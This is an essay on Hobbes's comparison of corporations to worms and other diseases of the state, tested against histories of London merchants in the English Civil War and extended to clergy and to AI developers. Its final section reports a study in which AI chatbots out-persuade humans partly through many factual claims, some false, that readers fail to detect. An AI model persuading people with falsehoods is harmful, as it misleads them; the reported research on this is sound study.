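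Hein Jessen explains the danger mainly by rivalry. Hobbes thought that independent rulers are always in the posture of gladiators, and Hein Jessen argues that associations inside the state would compete in the same way if they became self-sufficient. This seems right for a city that is close to independence, but it fits most corporations badly. A college with two farms and a chapel, for example, is not poised to fight rivals. Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms is better explained by many small drains on the state's money and authority than by rivalry.

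One could object that a king has less to fear from two hundred small corporations than from one big one, since they will often quarrel and he can play them off against each other. Hobbes doesn't consider this. He could reply that corporations, like worms in a body, can weaken a state without cooperating. But the damage would be slow, which may be why he put corporations among the lesser diseases.

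The ascarides in the next sentence do a different kind of harm. Hobbes compares these "little worms" to people who fancy themselves political experts and are "perpetually meddling with the fundamental laws". He says these people come mostly from the "lees of the people" and calls what they do molestation. He doesn't say that corporations breed such people, although he had seen how much arguing went on in a company's meetings.

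### The diseases that fit a single rich company

Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms concerns their number, so the diseases he lists just before it are more relevant to someone worried about one very rich company.

Hobbes compared pleurisy, in which he believed blood got into the membrane of the breast and caused inflammation, fever and "painful stitches", to a disease of the state in which treasure leaves its proper course and collects in "one or a few private men" through monopolies or "farms of the public revenues". A tax farmer paid the crown for the right to collect a tax and kept whatever he collected. If he paid £10,000 and took in £15,000, the subjects had paid £5,000 that never reached the state.

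Hobbes does not spell out why it is politically dangerous for a monopoly to leave too much of the country's wealth with a handful of people. He has just described a sovereign who can't pay for a war, so he may mean that the country has enough money but the state can't get at it. His complaint also goes beyond prices, since a monopoly could charge its customers fairly and still concentrate wealth in this way.

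A popular subject is another kind of danger. People ought to take their direction from the sovereign, but flattery and reputation draw them away to follow a man "of whose virtues and designs they have no knowledge". Hobbes compares this to witchcraft. His example is Julius Caesar, whom the people set up against the Senate. Caesar won his army's affection and then made himself master of both the Senate and the people. Hobbes thinks this happens more easily in a popular government than in a monarchy, because an army is so large that it can easily come to believe it is the people.

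Hobbes makes an exception for a popular man when the state has "very good caution of his fidelity", meaning good security for his loyalty. So popularity is not a disease in itself, and a sovereign can safely employ a well-loved general if he has some hold over the man. Hobbes doesn't say how much security is enough. He is also thinking of a person, and a company could be this kind of disease only if people were similarly attached to its head or its name.

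Hobbes gives an unusually precise test for when a town is too great. It must be able to supply "out of its own circuit" both the men for a great army and the money to pay them. A crowded but poor town would therefore not count, nor would a rich one with few men of fighting age. A town that meets the test is a danger even if it has never rebelled or raised troops, because it could do either without outside help, and for Hobbes command of the militia is by itself enough to make someone sovereign.

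A trading company with a monopoly, a celebrated governor and the means to pay its own army would have all these symptoms at once. It would be a serious danger to the state even if it were the only corporation in the country.

### Whether Hobbes meant towns or companies

Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms is often quoted in writing about business corporations. That use would be mistaken if he meant only towns, and more so if he meant only large boroughs that could arm themselves.

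Hobbes seems to have meant towns when he wrote of corporations, since he mentions them in the same sentence as the overgrown town, as part of a single "infirmity". Hein Jessen also thinks Hobbes meant the great cities, especially London, although he notes that the words "as also" could introduce something other than cities.

Better evidence comes from the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, which Hobbes translated himself. According to Hein Jessen, who takes the wording from Runciman, the Latin for "the great number of corporations" is *oppidorum incorporatum multitudo*, a multitude of incorporated towns. Hobbes calls a company of merchants *systema mercatorum* in chapter 22, so he had a phrase for merchants but did not use it in the passage comparing corporations to worms. This is not quite conclusive, because he made the translation seventeen years after the English edition and may have chosen the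 most familiar kind of corporation to help foreign readers.

Readers of the English edition had reason to think of merchant companies as well as towns. Seven chapters earlier, in *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, Hobbes had also called companies of merchants corporations and classed them with towns as bodies politic. Whatever makes a town a lesser commonwealth seems to make a company one too. Stern likewise treats companies and cities as forms of one institution.

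The suggestion that Hobbes meant large and armed boroughs is weaker. In the English sentence, the words about furnishing an army describe the town. If the corporations could also furnish an army, Hobbes would be naming the same danger twice. There also could not have been a "great number" of them, since hardly any English town except London could have paid for a great army. His incorporated towns were more likely ordinary boroughs, most of them harmless individually.

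Hobbes was probably thinking of towns, though not specifically armed ones. His reasoning also applies to companies, so critics can fairly quote his warning about corporations against a country that charters a great many of them. His comparison of wealth concentrated through monopolies to pleurisy better suits criticism of a single giant company.

### Muscles and worms

Hobbes seems to contradict himself. In chapter 22 he says that the sovereign creates corporations, and he compares lawful groups to muscles, which a body can't move without. But in chapter 29 he compares corporations to parasites. He can't just mean the unlawful ones, because he already likened those to wens, boils and abscesses at the end of chapter 22.

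Hein Jessen, following Runciman, thinks Hobbes made both comparisons because corporations resemble the state. A body with members and a head can do useful work for the sovereign, but the same structure lets it do without him. Such bodies may also form without his permission, so he has to regulate them strictly. This explains why Hobbes wanted corporations to have charters, but not why he still compared those that had them, such as the boroughs, to worms.

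Claassen's *Hobbes Meets the Modern Business Corporation* offers another interpretation, in which Hobbes leaves companies free to seek private profit within a public framework and objects only to what their privileges do to the market. But since Hobbes thinks merchants incorporate to get a monopoly, the company and the privilege are hard to separate. The interpretation also fits his comparison of monopolies to pleurisy better than his comparison of corporations to worms, because market failure can explain what is wrong with a company that overcharges for furs but not with having too many boroughs.

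Hobbes's emphasis on number suggests a simpler answer, that some corporations are useful but too many are harmful. His remark in chapter 22 that the variety of bodies politic is "almost infinite" seems to count against this view, because he makes it without any sign of alarm. But the remark concerns how much these bodies vary, not how many there are, and in that chapter he is explaining what corporations may lawfully do rather than how many a state can tolerate.

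The rest of chapter 29 further supports this answer. Many of the diseases it describes are things sovereigns do to themselves, such as promising away powers, granting monopolies, farming out their taxes and conquering countries they can't absorb. Hobbes thinks a sovereign has the right to do most of this, and that he can wreck the state by doing it. So it is consistent to say that a sovereign may lawfully create corporations but would be foolish to create a great many.

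A king could also easily have made the mistake of chartering too many corporations. Before the civil war, English kings thought that chartering boroughs made them stronger, because each grant confirmed their authority to make it. The town gained security for its privileges, and the king often gained some influence over who ran it. Each charter could be sensible on its own even as the total became dangerous. Hobbes sets no limit on the total, and he leaves the decision about each new charter to the sovereign, who benefits from granting it.

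## Whether merchants and corporations caused the English Civil War

When Hobbes listed the diseases of a state, he had in mind the war that broke out between Charles I and Parliament in 1642. He returned to it in *Behemoth, or the Epitome of the Civil Wars of England*, where he names the people he blames. His account can be a first test of his warning about corporations, and historians' work on London's merchants a second.

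Hobbes completed *Behemoth, or The Long Parliament* around 1668. It is a dialogue between A, who lived through the war, and B, a younger man who asks most of the questions. Hobbes spent the war in Paris, and A refers B to other histories for the details of the fighting, so the book is better evidence of what Hobbes thought had gone wrong than of what happened in London.

### Whom Hobbes blamed

A begins by saying that Charles could have found enough soldiers if he had had the money to pay them, because very few ordinary people cared about either cause and most would have fought for pay or plunder. But his treasury was low, and his enemies controlled the money of London and of "most cities and corporate towns in England".

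A's remark about corporate towns supports the view that when Hobbes compared corporations to worms, he feared that the state would lose money through its many ordinary boroughs. But it is only a remark, and Hobbes gives no sums.

When B asks who corrupted the people, A names seven groups. Three are religious: Presbyterian ministers, Catholics who wanted the Pope to govern, and the Protestant sects. The fourth is gentlemen who had read Greek and Roman praise of popular government and dominated the House of Commons. The fifth is London and the other great trading towns. The sixth is people who hoped to live off a war because they had wasted their fortunes or could find no honest work. The last is the people in general, since A thinks perhaps only one in ten thousand knew why he owed anyone obedience or taxes.

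Hobbes gives the trading towns one sentence in this list. He says they admired how the Low Countries had prospered after revolting against the king of Spain, and were inclined to think that a similar change of government would make them prosper too. He faults the towns here for this opinion and does not mention their charters or councils. Chartered companies are not on the list. He attacks the universities at length elsewhere in the book, but even though they are corporations in his scheme, he blames them for what they taught.

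### London's soldiers

In *Leviathan* Hobbes called a town too great if it could supply both the men and the money for a great army, and London was an obvious candidate. Perry Anderson, writing in the London Review of Books, puts its population in 1640 at perhaps 450,000, a tenth of the country's and more than ten times that of any other English town. By comparison, Paris in 1789 held no more than 650,000 of France's 25 million people.

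Hobbes describes London repeatedly rescuing Parliament's armies. In the autumn of 1642 Charles fought the Earl of Essex, Parliament's general, at Edgehill, then marched towards London and beat three regiments at Brentford. Parliament called out all of the City's trained bands (its part-time militia) and auxiliaries, which gave Essex a large army by the time Charles arrived, and Charles withdrew to Oxford. The next year Essex's army had dwindled, but trained bands and apprentices from London refilled its ranks, and he relieved Gloucester, which the king was besieging. After Sir William Waller lost another parliamentary army at Roundway Down, the City raised him a new one and paid for it with a weekly tax on every citizen, equal to the price of one meal's meat.

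B concludes that nearly every long or dangerous rebellion has "some such overgrown city with an army or two in its belly". London fits this description, and this part of Hobbes's warning holds up well. Christopher Hill, a historian with little sympathy for Hobbes's politics, also called London's men and money decisive in Charles's defeat, in The Spectator's *Revolution in ECT* (1961).

London was less self-sufficient than the test suggests, because its money came from trade with the rest of the country. In December 1642 Charles ordered his soldiers, under threat of severe punishment, not to interrupt goods on their way to the City. An older history, *The Civil War, to the execution of the King*, calls this kind but poor policy, because a blockade might have made the citizens hate him more but would also have thrown them into confusion and hindered their help to his enemies. If so, the king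 could have weakened the overgrown city without capturing it.

### Merchants, taxes and the poor

A says capital cities side with rebels because the grievances in such rebellions "are but taxes". Merchants, he says, are natural enemies of taxes because their only glory is to grow excessively rich by buying and selling.

B objects that people call the merchant's trade the most useful of all callings because it gives work to the poor. A replies that merchants make the poor sell their labour at prices the merchants set. He thinks most spinners and weavers could make a better living in Bridewell, London's house of correction. The workers make up a little of the loss by working carelessly, which harms the reputation of English goods. In *Leviathan* Hobbes had blamed low prices for English work on companies with the sole right to buy it. Here he blames merchants in general.

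The claim about taxes fits the evidence badly. The Londoners who paid for Waller's army were taxing themselves every week. Robert Brenner, whose *Merchants and Revolution* (1993) is the fullest study of London's overseas traders in this period, found that merchants generally accepted the customs duties that fell on them. Members of Parliament who did not directly pay these duties resisted them fiercely. In Anderson's summary, this was because landowners feared for the principle of secure property, even when the king was taxing only trade. Hobbes is more accurate when he has B observe that country freeholders, as well as tradesmen in the boroughs, usually elected whoever was most opposed to granting the king money.

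Hobbes's other generalisation about merchants is more accurate. A says they are usually the first to encourage a rebellion, because they trust in their own strength, and the first to repent, because the people who command that strength deceive them. *London and the Kingdom*, a history of the City, records calls for peace soon after Edgehill and disaffection in the trained bands after the first battle of Newbury in 1643. By then Parliament's most militant supporters in the City were losing power to smaller domestic traders. Once Parliament had won, these traders came to fear its army more than they feared the king, and between 1646 and 1648 they repeatedly joined the majority in the Commons in trying to make peace against the army's interests. But many of them had not led the City in 1642, so the Londoners who repented were partly a different group from those who had encouraged the rebellion.

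### Who controlled the City of London

Hobbes usually writes of London as if the whole city wanted the same thing. Valerie Pearl's book on the years 1625 to 1643, which Hill was reviewing, showed that the City's official government did not share its citizens' enthusiasm for Parliament. Historians, too, had assumed that it did. Pearl studied the available records of the City, its parishes and its companies, and wrote short biographies of the men who ruled London before and after the winter of 1641–42.

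Pearl found that most merchants and artisans supported Parliament, but the Lord Mayors, the aldermen and many members of the Common Council did not. The aldermen came from a small group of the richest merchants, who largely chose their own successors. The crown gave them customs farms, monopolies and knighthoods, and expected loyalty in return.

They also had the constitutional means to hold London back. The History of London's *London during the English Civil War* describes a Court of Aldermen with 26 members and a Common Council with 237. The aldermen had a veto, and the Lord Mayor decided when the Common Council met and dissolved, which suited a king who wanted a safe corporation.

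The opposition bypassed the City's rulers. When those rulers attached political conditions to their loans to Parliament, Isaac Penington, one of London's MPs, acted as middleman between Parliament and the lenders and attached conditions of his own. Petitions were supposed to go through the Common Council and the Lord Mayor, but Penington's supporters sent them through the City's MPs. They organised in taverns, at sermons and on the streets.

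On 21 December 1641 they won a majority on the Common Council. According to the Battlefields Trust's *London and the outbreak of the Civil War*, they then began moving power to it from the Lord Mayor and the aldermen. This mattered in January, when Charles tried to arrest five members of the Commons. The five hid in Coleman Street, where Penington lived, until the king left London. Penington later became Lord Mayor.

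Hobbes feared that a corporation would give rebels a ready-made leader, council and treasury. In London the corporation sided with the king for most of the crisis, and the people who organised against him had no charter. In Hobbes's terms they were a league, which he thought unlawful if the state did not know its purpose. But once they took over the corporation, they had what he feared, including the power to levy a weekly tax, which they had lacked as petitioners. The corporation therefore did little to start the resistance but a great deal to sustain it.

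Hill saw signs that lesser citizens in at least some other towns had also overthrown their rulers before the towns sided with Parliament. If that was common, the "corporate towns" whose purses A complains about were not naturally inclined to rebel either.

Hull is another awkward case. Charles kept his weapons for the north of England there, and when he came for them in 1642, Sir John Hotham, whom Parliament had made governor, shut the gates. Parliament defended him by claiming that the king held every town only in trust for the people, whom it represented. B answers that people can have a representative for a limited purpose, such as delivering a petition, and that delivering their petition does not make him the owner of their towns. Hobbes is applying to Parliament the same rule he uses to keep corporations within their charters. The town's own officers did not lead the defiance, and Hull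 was dangerous because of its walls and arsenal, which it would have had without a charter.

### Which merchants backed the king

Pearl described a conflict between the City's rulers and its ordinary citizens, while Brenner looked for one among the overseas merchants. He used the archives of the great trading companies and evidence on people who traded outside them to trace networks of partnership and kinship, and he distinguished three groups.

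| Merchants | Main trade | Protection from competitors | Position in 1641–42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant Adventurers | Cloth to northern Europe | A royal monopoly | Did not support Parliament |
| Levant and East India merchants | Silks, spices and currants from the Mediterranean and Asia | Royal monopolies | Loyal to the king |
| Colonial traders | Tobacco, sugar and furs from the Americas | None | Backed Parliament |

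The Levant and East India merchants were often the same people as Pearl's aldermen. The historian John Morrill notes in *Conflict Probable or Inevitable* that, on Brenner's account, these merchants increasingly dominated the City's government and its commercial wealth, and held many of the crown's monopolies.

In *A New Social Interpretation*, Gentles explains the bargain behind their loyalty. Landowners were resisting taxation and the yield of the main land tax was falling, so the crown found it easier to tax a few merchants who handled a great deal of wealth. In return, the merchants got exclusive rights to trade with particular parts of the world and the right to collect import duties for the crown. The monopolists and tax farmers whom Hobbes blamed for the state's pleurisy were therefore the king's closest allies in London.

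The friendship between the City of London's leaders and Charles I depended on what the king did for them. In the late 1620s Charles demanded so much money for his wars that the City's leaders allied with the opposition in Parliament and merchants stopped shipping goods. He won them back in the 1630s, when he ruled without Parliament and he and the City again needed each other.

The colonial traders had no such reason to support him. Brenner's central figure is Maurice Thomson, who emigrated to Virginia in his teens, became a ship's captain and built up the largest tobacco business in the Atlantic. Adams (1995), in a review also titled *Merchants and Revolution*, pairs him with Samuel Vassall, who traded with Massachusetts and sat for London in Parliament. In 1640 Thomson carried a mass petition from London to the king at York. When the Long Parliament met that November, a Scottish army was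 occupying the north, and Parliament needed City loans to pay it. The colonial traders and their allies regulated the flow of this money.

In the spring of 1641 Charles gave up the power to dissolve Parliament without its consent. Supporters of the measure had presented it to the Commons as security for Parliament's creditors. So the king lost a major power more than a year before the war, partly because of the need to borrow from merchants. Once the war began, the colonial traders took control of the customs and much of the navy's finances, and supplied at least sixty of their own ships.

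Support for the king and Parliament did not divide neatly between men with charters and men without them. Thomson's group worked closely with the Earl of Warwick and other noblemen who ran chartered colonising companies. These included the Bermuda Company, which Hobbes had helped William Cavendish run in the 1620s, and the Providence Island Company. Bauer cites Brenner's finding that only these two managed to operate effectively under gentlemen instead of City merchants. Gentles adds that the leaders of the colonising companies were prominent among those behind the petition of twelve peers that asked Charles to summon a parliament in 1640.

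The colonising companies are better evidence for Hobbes's warning than the East India Company. They presumably gave the king's critics a lawful reason to meet, raise money and plan together during the eleven years when no parliament sat. Their charters did not make them loyal to the king, because the American trade was open to newcomers and they did not depend on him to keep competitors out.

### Why Hobbes regretted the end of the monopolies

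The bargain between the king and the companies also helps to explain why Hobbes complained in *Behemoth* that the Long Parliament had left the kingdom short of money by suppressing all monopolies, even though he had called them a disease. Parliament's supporters also considered monopolies harmful. *Political Patents of Monopoly* (2014), a thesis on the attacks on monopolies between 1628 and 1648, finds that tradesmen complained in pamphlets that monopolies concentrated wealth in a few hands at everyone else's expense.

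Hobbes could still have thought that abolishing monopolies was a badly timed cure. It would have spread wealth more widely, but it also took money from a king who was already short of it. That probably worsened another of Hobbes's diseases of a commonwealth, a treasury that can't pay for a war.

Brenner's evidence points to a further drawback. A merchant whose profits depend on a royal monopoly has good reason to keep the king strong enough to enforce it. In *Leviathan* Hobbes says that a popular man is no danger to the state if it has good security for his loyalty, and a monopoly could be security of this kind. So in 1642 companies' interest in their privileges helped keep rich merchants loyal to the crown, even though such an interest looks like the start of a rival power.

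But the king's privileges had won him the support of only a few people, the merchants who ruled London. The great companies shut the city's retailers, artisans and sailors out of most overseas trade, and many of these people followed Thomson and Penington. When Thomson, Penington and their followers took over the City, the loyal merchants had no army of their own and could do little for Charles, who lost London.

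The colonial traders did not oppose state favours in principle. After the king's execution, the new republic put Thomson and his friends in charge of the navy and the customs, and forced open the East India Company. It also went to war with the Dutch. Hobbes says the trading towns had hoped to prosper like the Dutch by copying their revolt.

### Whether London's part amounts to a cause

None of this shows that merchants started the war. A Scottish rebellion against Charles's new prayer book forced him to turn to Parliament, and a Catholic revolt in Ireland in 1641 led to a struggle over control of the army. Anderson, who admires Brenner's book, thinks these religious conflicts were the decisive trigger. Morrill and Conrad Russell, two of the historians Brenner was arguing against, also gave religion the most weight.

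Brenner argues that the Commons was almost unanimous in the summer of 1641, and that unrest in London then divided the landowners. They had to decide which they feared more, a vengeful king or the crowds protecting Parliament from him. In his account, leaders such as John Pym sided with the crowds because they had long known the merchants who helped to organise them.

Anderson doubts that this can explain how half the landed class behaved. Hardly any landowners had influence in London, so few of those who sided with Parliament can have been confident of controlling the city's crowds. Geography is also a difficulty, because the south and east mostly sided with Parliament and the distant north and west with the king, though landowners near London might be expected to have been the most alarmed by disorder there.

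The evidence that merchants made the war possible is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they caused the quarrel. This is close to Hobbes's view. He lists the trading towns fifth among the corrupters of the people, but he starts with the towns' money when he explains why Charles could not raise an army. If the quarrel had been the same but London had had only twenty thousand people, Charles would probably have reached Westminster in November 1642.

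## Hobbes's fear of a rival authority over belief, from clergy to AI developers

Hobbes thought preachers did more than merchants to turn the English against their king, and in *Leviathan* he ranks a rival clergy as a more pressing danger than corporations.

One reason is that a corporation such as a guild can impose only small punishments, and the sovereign can cancel its charter. Priests who claim authority from God have no charter to lose, and they can threaten people with eternal torment, which Hobbes calls "a greater punishment than the death of Nature" in chapter 38 (quoted in LitCharts' study guide *Leviathan*). He calls the power of such priests "ghostly", which then meant spiritual, though he also played on the word's association with ghosts.

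### Why subjects cannot have two masters

Defenders of a separate church authority held that church and state had different jobs, one caring for souls and the other for bodies and property. Hobbes answers them in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sin is nothing but the transgression of the law.
2. So whoever has the right to declare what is sin also has, in effect, the right to declare what is law.
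3. The civil sovereign declares what is law as well. Every subject therefore has two masters, who both want their commands obeyed as law.
4. Nobody can do this when the commands conflict. Either one master is subordinate to the other, and then only one of them is sovereign, or there are two states with the same subjects.

Hobbes argues that the civil power always keeps a large part of the people because it is more visible and stands in "the clearer light of natural reason". But he says people fear darkness and ghosts more than other things, so the spiritual power will always have enough followers to trouble a state, and sometimes to destroy it.

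Suppose a king orders a farmer to pay for a war and can imprison him if he refuses. The farmer's preacher declares the war sinful and tells him he will burn forever if he pays. If the farmer believes the preacher, he has good reason to choose prison.

The first step is the weakest, because most people distinguish sins from crimes. A church can forbid gluttony while the state ignores it, and someone who fasts on Fridays defies neither. Hobbes could give up this step and still ask who decides when church and state disagree about which of them has authority over a matter. If the clergy decide, they can extend their authority to anything by calling it a matter of sin.

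His comparison of this disease to epilepsy draws on the introduction to *Leviathan*, where sovereignty is the soul of the state, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move its limbs. Hobbes believed that in epilepsy a wind in the head obstructs the roots of the nerves and jerks the limbs about, so that the sufferer may fall into water or fire. Similarly, when a clergy moves subjects with its own promises of reward and threats of punishment, the state falls into oppression or civil war. Worms, to which he compared corporations, weaken a body slowly, but a seizure can suddenly kill a strong person. This may be why Hobbes thought the clergy a much more pressing danger.

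### Cardinal Bellarmine and indirect power

Hobbes's main opponent on this subject was Robert Bellarmine, a Jesuit cardinal who defended the Pope's authority over kings. Rose's *Hobbes contra Bellarmine* reports that Hobbes saw him at Vespers in the Pope's chapel in 1614 and described him in his travel journals as a "little, lean old man". In *Thomas Hobbes and Cardinal Bellarmine*, Springborg thinks people still underestimate how much arguments about the papacy shaped early modern theories of the state.

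Bellarmine's position was more moderate than Hobbes's talk of two kingdoms might suggest. He denied that the Pope was lord of the world or had any direct civil power in the lands of other princes. But he held that the Pope had supreme civil power there *indirectly*, because the Pope could not always save souls without it. In Bellarmine's view, the Pope could depose a king who endangered his subjects' salvation.

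Hobbes replies in chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, "Of Power Ecclesiastical", that calling the Pope's power over kings indirect describes only how he got it. Other sovereigns get their right from the consent of the people they govern, while the Pope claims his from God without asking the people, but he can use it in the same ways. He also claims to be the only judge of whether deposing a king would help to save souls, so he may do it "as often as he will". Hobbes cites a decree of the Fourth Lateran Council under which subjects no longer owed obedience to a king who failed to purge his kingdom of heretics and stayed excommunicated for a year.

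Bellarmine also argued that civil power exists for the sake of spiritual ends and must therefore obey whoever is in charge of those ends. Hobbes answered that one activity can serve another without making the people who practise it anyone's subjects. Saddle-making exists for the sake of riding, but a saddler doesn't have to obey every rider.

This reply works against Bellarmine's inference, but the point about who judges matters more for other bodies. An organisation with one narrow purpose can claim unlimited power if it alone decides what that purpose requires.

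### The kingdom of fairies

In the last chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes borrows a test from a Roman judge who used to ask *cui bono*, meaning who gained from the crime. He applies it to the doctrine that the Church now on earth is the kingdom of God. If that is true, Christ must have a lieutenant to tell people what he commands, and the Pope gains a monarchy over all Christendom. Hobbes concludes that the popes were responsible for the doctrine. He also blames the Presbyterians, who had rejected the Pope's authority but kept the doctrine, and could then excommunicate their own king.

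Hobbes applies the same test, asking who benefits, to a dozen other teachings. Private confession, for instance, gave the clergy better intelligence about princes than princes had about the clergy. Exempting priests from the civil law left many people enjoying the state's protection while paying nothing towards it. The test is a reasonable way to decide whom to suspect, but people can profit from a doctrine they sincerely believe, or one that is true, just as Hobbes hoped to gain readers from his own.

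He then compares the clergy to the fairies of English folk tales. Fairies have one universal king, Oberon, and the clergy have the Pope. Nobody can seize a fairy and make it answer for the harm it does, and churchmen likewise "vanish away from the tribunals of civil justice". Fairies skim the cream from dairies, and the clergy take the cream of the land through tithes. Fairies exist only in the minds of people who have heard old stories, just as the Pope's power outside his own territory exists only in the fear of those who believe in it.

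Hobbes thinks the danger from the clergy depended on timing. Rulers could easily have stopped the clergy's doctrine when it was new and their own power was whole. Once their subjects believed it, there was no human remedy, and rulers who resisted too early only strengthened the clergy. Yet Henry VIII and Elizabeth I, he says, had no great difficulty in casting the Pope out of England. He blames the earlier rulers who let the universities teach the doctrine, not the Emperor Frederick for humbly holding the Pope's stirrup, since Frederick's subjects would not have stood for anything else.

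### Universities and the control of teaching

Brown's *Hobbes and the Treason of the Intellectuals* takes its theme from Hobbes's remark in *Behemoth* that the universities had been to England "as the wooden horse to the Trojans". The universities had trained both the preachers and the gentlemen in Parliament whom Hobbes blamed for the civil war.

*Behemoth* is weak evidence of how much the preachers achieved, because Hobbes relied on a published chronicle by James Heath, a royalist. Hobbes also claims that most common soldiers would have fought for pay, in which case sermons explain less of why they fought. He argues more generally that power rests only on what people believe. If that is right, a king can lose his army because his soldiers' beliefs change, even if he hasn't been defeated in battle.

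Hobbes's remedy was to keep the universities but improve them. In the conclusion of *Leviathan*, which Pomona College's *Epilogue* quotes, he calls them "the fountains of civil, and moral doctrine". Preachers and gentry learn doctrine there and pass it on to everyone else, so a sovereign who controls the universities does not need to police every preacher. Hobbes suggests that the universities could teach *Leviathan*.

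In chapter 42 Hobbes makes the sovereign "supreme pastor" of his people. All other clergy teach by the sovereign's authority, just as judges and generals act by it. Bishops ought to begin their letters "By the favour of the King's Majesty", and when they write "by divine providence" instead, they "slyly slip off the collar" of their subjection. A king may let the Pope appoint his clergy, as long as the king can remove him from that role. The king may accept schoolmasters on a stranger's recommendation but never at a stranger's command, especially if the stranger stands to profit from bad teaching.

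Hobbes does not think this gives the sovereign power over what people privately believe. Belief and unbelief, he writes, "never follow men's commands". If a king forbids Christianity, his subjects may deny Christ aloud and keep their faith, because the denial is the king's act. He asks critics to imagine a Muslim whose Christian king orders him to attend church on pain of death. If they say the Muslim should refuse, they authorise every private person to disobey for the sake of religion, true or false, and if they say he should go, they allow him what they deny to Christians.

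### The liberal objection

Liberals reply that this gives the state the power Hobbes feared in the clergy. John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that a magistrate has only outward force, which can't produce faith. Hobbes agrees, so the argument weakens his position less than it might seem to. He wants the state to choose who teaches people when they are young, and that can work without any force.

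John Stuart Mill's complaint in *On Liberty* (1859) is therefore more troubling for Hobbes. Mill feared that a general state education would mould people to be exactly alike, in whatever way suited the dominant power in the government. Nobody would then notice the government's mistakes. Hobbes says in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that no doctrine contrary to peace can be true, so a sovereign who suppresses such doctrines suppresses no truths. But the sovereign also decides which doctrines are contrary to peace, and he can confuse the public good with his own just as a pope can.

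Hobbes partly sees the difficulty. *The Universities have been to this nation, as the wooden horse was* (2018) reproduces an exchange from *Behemoth* in which one speaker asks how anyone can safely teach justice when powerful people stand to lose by it and could punish him. The other answers that someone has already demonstrated the rules of justice, evidently meaning Hobbes. The question applies equally to a king who appoints all the teachers. Another passage in *Behemoth* illustrates well what liberals fear. A speaker suggests that killing perhaps a thousand seditious ministers before they preached would have been better than a war that killed a hundred thousand people.

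Yet Hobbes writes near the end of *Leviathan* that "there ought to be no power over the consciences of men" except the word of God. By 1651 the bishops and then the Presbyterians had lost their power in England, and people could follow whichever preacher they liked. Hobbes says this is "perhaps the best" arrangement, if it causes no contention. He is not defending free speech, because he still thinks that words and actions are subject to the civil power. But he allows that many competing teachers might be safe, even though a single independent clergy was not.

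### What AI developers teach

The companies that build AI chatbots also decide, to some extent, what a large part of the public hears. The main developers write down how their models should behave, then train them towards answers that fit. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model, and both above the user's. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested political questions, which Hobbes might have found reassuring, but someone at each company still has to decide which questions are contested.

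OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Many of them ask for help with code or recipes, so the figure measures the size of the audience but is little evidence of what it hears about politics. There are few developers by comparison, and Hobbes's image of the fountain fits their position well. Businesses build their own products on a few models, and most people who use those products never see where the answers come from.

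*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides decent evidence on how well these models persuade. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

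To find good human opponents, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 laypeople, kept roughly the top tenth, and recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
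| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top tournament performers | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead, and long careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

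In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead to the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A conversation's persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in it, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

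Hobbes describes a different mechanism. His clergy frightened people and smothered their understanding with "strange and hard words", whereas the AI gave people many plain factual claims, some of them false. Other studies mostly support the importance of facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI moved voters with relevant facts and evidence. The same review found conflicting results on tailoring a message to its reader, with one study reporting a clear benefit and another only a small one. So a company that learns people's secrets from their chats, as priests did from confession, may not become much more persuasive by using those secrets.

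The effects also fade. When the researchers surveyed the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A two-point shift on a policy question is far short of a willingness to risk prison, and nobody in these experiments was arguing about whether to obey the state. The main uncertainty is whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which the experiments don't show. Hobbes's preachers addressed the same audience every Sunday, and many people talk to a chatbot more often than that.

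### Authority over the expected future

Companies might also gain authority by persuading people that they know what is coming. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Barkett argues that both essays present advanced AI as the next stage of human history, mention the risks without letting them change the forecast, and describe a good future that nobody could reach without firms like theirs. Readers then come to see commercial decisions as inevitable, and don't think of asking for a different pace or different people in charge.

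The resemblance to Hobbes's popes is close, since they too described a kingdom in which they were the necessary lieutenants. But Barkett is more careful than Hobbes about motive and says Amodei's essay is not evidence of bad faith.

The evidence for a claim about authority is thin. Barkett studied two essays and acknowledges not examining whether readers believed them. The two men may have written similarly because they had similar investors to please or had read each other. Forecasts also differ from revelation because events can prove them wrong. People will notice if the diseases are still there in ten years, but they could not check what the clergy said about purgatory.

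### Which parts of Hobbes's argument apply to developers

Unlike Hobbes's clergy, AI developers threaten no punishment after death, claim no jurisdiction over anyone, and compete with each other. Whether these differences matter depends on which of his arguments one applies.

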